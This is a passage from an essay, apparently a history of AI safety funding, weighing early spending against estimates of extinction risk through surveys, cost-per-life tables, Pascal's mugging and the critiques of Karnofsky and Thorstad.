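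They also report an interview with a computer science professor who said they avoided AI safety because working on it would have meant losing funding and supporting fewer students. This complicates the complaint about private money, because ordinary research funders were also shaping the field by discouraging researchers from joining it. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing Gebru and Torres's paper, made a similar complaint about mainstream computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seems to limit what computer science researchers can publish.

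## How the spending compared with the stakes

The field's supporters complained that hardly anyone was funding AI safety. They compared budgets of $9 million in 2017 or $18 million in 2019 with a danger that might kill everyone, and concluded that the world was spending far too little. They needed to show both that the danger was serious and that more money would reduce it, but they wrote far more about the danger than about what the money would do.

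### The value of the future

Bostrom set out the argument about future lives in 2003. On cautious assumptions, he estimated that humanity loses about 100 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling other galaxies, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He still concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should care much more about safety than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

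In 2013 he made a similar argument that counted only lives on Earth. The planet should stay habitable for about another billion years. If its population stays at a billion during that time and each person lives for a century, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability).

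These calculations assume that future people matter as much as present ones and that humanity could last a very long time. They apply equally to asteroids and are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

### How likely a catastrophe seemed

The most useful evidence from the period on AI itself is a 2016 survey of researchers that AI Impacts helped run. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, reports the main results. Half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term effects of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Seventy percent agreed with Stuart Russell's broad argument for why advanced AI with the wrong values might be dangerous. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give safety research higher priority, and only 12% wanted it to have lower priority.

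Only about a fifth of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The 5% is also conditional on somebody building human-level AI, so it isn't the chance of a catastrophe by any particular date. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers again gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave much higher numbers.

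Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier expert survey, found that respondents put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. That figure is hard to compare with 5%, because an outcome can be bad without being close to extinction.

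Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI would destroy humanity's potential within a century. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained this figure as the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of the future. His estimate for all existential risks together was one in six, which AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) describes as "very rough".

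Ord took his 50% chance of human-level AI arriving this century from the general view among AI researchers. The 20% chance of it turning out extremely badly is his own judgement, and is much more pessimistic than theirs. If that chance were 5%, the overall risk would be 2.5% instead of Ord's 10%. He thought the difference mattered less than it seems, because even a 1% risk would make AI a global priority.

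*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects later estimates. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Some heads of AI companies have mentioned figures of 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it below 0.01%. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases. They show that many people who knew the technology thought the risk was substantial, but they don't narrow down its size much.

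### Dung beetles, ice cream and start-ups

Bostrom often pointed out that academics neglected the subject. In his 2013 paper he counted articles in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* also mentions snowboarding as a topic he thought less important. It calls his complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that someone will always devote a career to any topic.

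A better objection is that the count misses much of the relevant research. An article on dung beetles will almost certainly name them, whereas a virologist who studies how pandemics spread has no reason to mention human extinction. The comparison was fairer for AI, because there was very little academic research on the danger under any name in the early 2000s. But the number of articles on a subject is a poor measure of how much people spend on it.

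*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works on nuclear and biological dangers, reports Ord's remark that people spend more on ice cream than on protecting humanity's long-term future. Worldwide ice cream sales are tens of billions of dollars a year. If they are $50 billion, the AI safety field's entire spending in 2019 equaled about three hours of sales.

The claim is clearly true for AI. For existential risk as a whole, it is true only if one excludes spending that has other purposes. Governments and companies spend far more on clean energy and public health than the world spends on ice cream, and some of that work makes the worst outcomes less likely. Wiblin and colleagues mention another of the book's comparisons, that the Biological Weapons Convention has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. That comparison at least concerns an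 organisation with a definite job, but it leaves out what individual countries spend on preventing biological attacks.

The comparison with investment in AI seems more relevant, because that money pays for building the technology. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, and that the amount was growing by around 50% a year. The $5 billion is more than 750 times Farquhar's estimate of $6.56 million for AI safety in the same year.

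The $5 billion figure came from CB Insights, a company that tracks investments, and AI Impacts had not checked it. It covers more than 550 start-ups, including many that only used AI for other purposes, such as searching a database of wines. The largest deal was Volkswagen's $300 million investment in Gett, a ride-hailing app that used AI to decide where to send its cars. That deal was about 46 times the year's AI safety spending, but very little of Volkswagen's money can have brought human-level AI closer.

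The $5 billion also excludes robotics companies, the research budgets of large firms such as Google, and all public funding. Since Google owned DeepMind, the figure omits some of the work that worried people most. Actual spending on research towards general AI could therefore have been much lower or higher than $5 billion.

The gap is much smaller when spending on AI safety is compared with public funding for AI research. In 2016 the US National Science Foundation expected to spend $194.9 million on the division that covered AI. AI was roughly one of the division's three programmes, so an equal split would have given it about $65 million. On that basis, the whole world's spending on AI safety was about a tenth of one American agency's spending on AI research, which is still small but much larger than one part in 750.

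Even a perfect version of this ratio couldn't show how much to spend on safety. Investors in Gett expected a profit and people who buy ice cream reliably get it, but a donor to AI safety in 2016 had much less idea what the money would buy.

### What a life might cost

Spending was small compared with the stakes. Farquhar forecast that the field would spend about $9 million in 2017, when the world had about 7.5 billion people. A 5% chance that all of them die is equivalent to 375 million expected deaths, so the forecast spending came to 2.4 cents per expected death.

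Spending per expected death was low under almost any of the published estimates. It was 4 cents with Metaculus's three percentage points and $12 with LeCun's 0.01%. The calculation is slightly unfair, because it compares one year's spending with a risk that might lie decades ahead. But if the field had spent $9 million a year for 50 years, the total would have been $450 million, which is still only $1.20 for each expected death at a 5% risk.

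However, 2.4 cents is the amount people were spending per expected death, not the cost of preventing one. If no spending in 2017 could have made AI safer, spending more would have been a waste, however many lives were at risk.

To decide what to give, a donor needs to know how much a donation reduces the risk. Suppose the donation is $10 million, and count only the people alive in 2017:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
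| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 750,000 | $13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| 1 in 3.75 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 7.5 | $1.3 million |

GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The donation to AI safety is therefore a better buy than bed nets only if it reduces the risk by more than about one in 3.75 million. Nobody had evidence good enough to show whether a grant to MIRI or FHI would reduce the risk by that much. The total risk, which the surveys tried to measure, matters in the table only as an upper limit on how much risk a donor could remove.

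A donor can get a rough sense of the range by considering the field as a whole. If $1 billion of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, then $10 million would lower it by one in 10,000 on average. If $10 million would lower it by only one in a billion, then $1 billion would lower it by only one in 10 million. Someone who believes that must think AI safety research is almost useless. That view was defensible for some of the early projects, but it is harder to defend for everything the field might ever try.

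A donation could also do harm, which the table does not account for. Some effective altruists think Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI made the risk worse by speeding up AI development.

If extinction would also prevent the 10 million billion future lives that Bostrom estimates, the donation in the last row saves 10 million lives instead of 7.5 lives, at $1 each. A donor who accepts his figure will prefer AI safety research to bed nets even if the research is almost certain to fail.

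Spending more can be justified by the benefit to people alive today alone. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be worthwhile.

The paper then considers the case where spending does little to reduce the risk. In its model, the best amount to spend depends on the product of the size of the risk, the value of life, and the effectiveness of spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk, a life worth 180 years of consumption, and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income. Most of the cases in the paper justify spending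 at least 1% of GDP a year, even without counting future generations.

If effectiveness were a hundred times lower still, the same formula would give about 0.018% of income. For the United States in 2019, that would have been nearly $4 billion, about 200 times what the whole field spent. But the paper is about a danger that might be close, and in 2016 the average researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The model also assumes there is always something useful to buy, and it isn't clear what $4 billion a year could have bought before 2020.

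### "Even an infinitesimal chance"

Some donors thought they didn't need to know how effective the research was. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that supporters of the Singularity Institute often told him it deserved money if there was "even an infinitesimal chance" that it was right, because so much was at stake.

He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an unimaginably large benefit. The man doesn't believe the story, but he can't be certain it is false. However small a probability he gives it, the stranger can promise a benefit large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people think he should keep his wallet, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

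Karnofsky argued that an estimate of how much good something does is a measurement, and that a very uncertain measurement should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose a donor's experience suggests that most charities have effects near zero, with a typical spread of 1 on some scale. A new charity estimates its effect at 10, with a margin of error of 10. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped, the standard rule for combining evidence implies that the donor should expect an effect of 10 divided by 101, or about 0.1. If the charity instead estimates 100 with a margin of error of 100, the donor should expect only about 0.01, so the larger claim, without better evidence, makes the charity less attractive.

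This result depends on the donor's starting beliefs following a bell curve. If a few charities achieve thousands of times more than the rest, a bell curve understates the chance of finding one, and a large estimate deserves more weight. Karnofsky has since spent much of his career looking for such exceptions. But his argument still shows why people shouldn't act on an estimate that only multiplies a huge number by a made-up small one.

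According to Karnofsky, the institute's most prominent people agreed that the argument was bad. He cited comments by Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, and understood them to mean that people should support the institute only if they thought it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. On this point he disagreed more with some of the institute's donors than with its leaders.

Both sides therefore needed a reasonable estimate of how much good the institute could do, and they disagreed about it. Muehlhauser had argued that AI was the most important existential risk. Karnofsky answered that this showed only how valuable solving the problem would be, not how likely a donor was to help solve it. The surveys don't settle this either. A 5% risk is large enough that worrying about AI is nothing like believing the mugger, but the chance that a particular donation prevents a catastrophe may still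 be extremely small.

A donation can be worth making even if it has only a small chance of making a difference. People sensibly vote even though one vote almost never decides an election, because many votes together do. Donating to AI safety is similar if the field as a whole has a decent chance of succeeding, but it is more like accepting the mugger's offer if that chance is remote and nobody can estimate it, which is roughly what Karnofsky thought of Friendliness theory in 2012.

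### Whether neglect meant high returns

Effective altruists could estimate indirectly what a donation would achieve by looking at how little others were giving. In most fields the best projects get money first, so later money goes to worse ones. If every doubling of the field's budget reduces the risk by the same amount, another $1 million does about ten times as much good when the budget is $10 million as when it is $100 million. By this reasoning, a field that spent $9 million a year should have offered donors excellent opportunities.

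But a problem can also receive little money because nobody knows how to solve it. Karnofsky warned donors in 2012 not to support an organisation just because no other group was working on its cause. A research team may also need to reach a minimum size to be useful, since half of the Friendly AI team that Muehlhauser wanted might achieve much less than half of what the full team would.

*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* makes the sceptical argument more precise by considering a government that cares only about people alive today and divides a fixed budget among several dangers. Each extra dollar spent on a danger reduces its probability by less than the dollar before. The government does best when the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same expected number of lives, since otherwise it could save more by moving money. A danger with a small budget would then be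 one where extra money quickly becomes less useful, and a donor who added more could expect to save no more lives than by spending it on another danger.

Even a donor who cares about the distant future might not do better by focusing on extinction. Suppose another danger would kill a quarter of the population, and the government has already balanced its spending so that the last dollar on each danger is worth the same to it. If the population would stay a quarter smaller forever, the loss of future lives would also be a quarter of the loss from extinction, so the last dollar on each would be worth the same to the donor too. If the population would recover, only a small share of future lives would be lost, and preventing extinction would be much more valuable to the donor. Part of the case for concentrating on extinction therefore depends on how well survivors would recover.

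This model describes AI before 2020 poorly, because no government had weighed the danger and decided that $9 million was enough. There is also a good economic reason to expect governments to spend too little. A country that pays to make AI safer gets only a small part of the benefit, because the rest goes to other countries and to people not yet born, who have the most to gain. Private companies get an even smaller part. A lecture by an Australian minister, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), discusses this problem in terms of public goods and future generations.

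Neglect is therefore weak evidence of high returns here, and the results of the grants add a little more. Six of the roughly eight projects that Open Philanthropy's money added to the 2015 competition went fairly well, so the field had not run out of reasonable projects at a budget of a few million dollars. But this falls far short of showing that they reduced the risk of extinction by one in 3.75 million.

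### People or money

Money could help only if it could hire people to do the work. Early evidence suggests that a lack of money was not the Singularity Institute's worst problem. In a comment below Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser described improvements made since he arrived, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and ordinary bookkeeping. The institute had gone without them for 11 years, although they were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He blamed many of these omissions on "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

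A few years later, money was clearly scarce. The centre at Cambridge had famous founders but couldn't pay researchers until 2015. Applicants to that year's grant competition asked for about $100 million. Even if only a tenth of that was for new safety work, it exceeded the competition's budget.

By 2018 money was largely no longer the main constraint. MIRI's workshops for programmers produced only one full-time hire that year, Oxford could not spend much of FHI's largest grant, and the Long-Term Future Fund had left most of its money unspent. An extra million dollars would have achieved little immediately at any of the three.

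The shortage of researchers was partly due to a shortage of money. Companies paid AI researchers several times what a charity or university could offer, and MIRI began to raise its salaries for that reason. Higher pay would have attracted some people, but it could not quickly produce researchers experienced enough to supervise others. Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid for up to five years of doctoral study, so a student who started in 2018 might not finish until 2023.

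The 2019 figures suggest an average of about $165,000 per researcher, so $10 million would pay for about 60 researchers for a year. But the field had only around 110 published researchers in 2019, so it could not have found 60 more good ones in a few months. If donors had begun to pay for doctoral students in 2010, many more would have been available. The best argument that early spending was too low is that it left the field unable to use later funding well.

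### Thorstad's criticism

In the 2020s the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the estimates of what the future is worth. He argued that preventing extinction this century is valuable only if humanity survives the following centuries, and that people who think the present is very dangerous often have no good reason to expect the future to be safe.

Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, which is Ord's estimate for this one. Humanity will then complete five more centuries on average, counting this one. If somebody removes all the risk from this century but can't change the later ones, humanity will certainly complete this century and can expect five more after it, for a total of six and a gain of one. If the risk is one in 100 per century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain is again one.

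One century of human life is an enormous amount to save, but it is far less than Bostrom's billion years, and a higher risk doesn't make it larger. Thorstad concluded that pessimism about existential risk makes the astronomical estimates harder to defend, although the same people usually hold both views.

Thorstad also argued that Bostrom's reductions in risk are larger than they look. In Bostrom's calculation, a reduction of one-millionth of one percentage point means an extra one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century on average. Ord's rough upper limit for natural risks alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is about 50 times higher. Thorstad also questioned the assumption that the planet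 would stay full of people, since populations can shrink for ordinary reasons.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period, which he calls the Precipice, could last only a few centuries, because humanity will either destroy itself or learn to lower the risks. If humanity survives this century and the risk then falls to one in 10,000 per century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point would then add about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk instead stays at one in six per century, the same cut adds only 0.06 of a century.

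The result therefore depends on whether the risk will fall that far and stay there. Some people expect safe, superintelligent AI to bring this about by protecting humanity from all its other dangers, which was part of the Singularity Institute's original hope. It might, but advanced AI could also help people invent new weapons, and nobody has shown which effect would be greater. A donor could fairly answer that even a 1% chance of a safe future is worth a whole century in this example, since 1% is not infinitesimal. But the smaller the chance and the longer the imagined future, the more this reply resembles the argument that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected.

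Thorstad's criticism hardly affects the table of costs per life, which counts only people alive in 2017. A donor who thinks $10 million can reduce the risk by one in 10,000 can justify the gift without counting future generations. But if the donor thinks the reduction is only one in a billion, the case for the gift depends on future generations, and Thorstad's criticism is a good reason to hesitate.

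### The claims of the present

Other critics thought the money should go to harms AI was already causing. In the Nautilus extract, Ord acknowledged serious concerns about discrimination, unemployment, oppressive surveillance and the conduct of war, and explained that his book was about risks on the largest scale.

This criticism became much more prominent after 2020, as more people began to take the risk of extinction seriously. In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that global priorities should be humanity's most important and urgent problems. They accepted that recent advances in AI had brought new risks but questioned whether extinction belonged at the top of the list.

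The victims of a biased program need help now, whereas work on advanced AI can benefit from waiting, because later researchers will know more about how it behaves. Early researchers had to guess, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that much of MIRI's work would be irrelevant if deep learning succeeded soon, as it did. Ord argued for starting early because progress might come suddenly and preparing for it could take more than a couple of decades. He quoted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who wanted to use the "downtime" before things became serious. AI's rapid progress since then makes this look like good advice, though it is a better argument for training people and building institutions than for any particular theory from 2010.

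The two causes also overlap. Methods for studying what happens inside a neural network can expose discrimination as well as dangerous goals, and a government that can regulate ordinary AI systems will be better prepared for more powerful ones. But the causes compete for researchers, attention and some donors.

Work on biased software was probably not the main alternative for many of the field's donors. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for about half of the spending in 2019, also gave to GiveWell's recommended charities, which protect people from malaria. At $5,000 per life saved, the roughly $51 million the field spent from 2014 to 2019 could have saved about 10,000 people. To do as much good for people alive at the time, the field's work would have had to lower the risk of extinction by a little more than one in a million.
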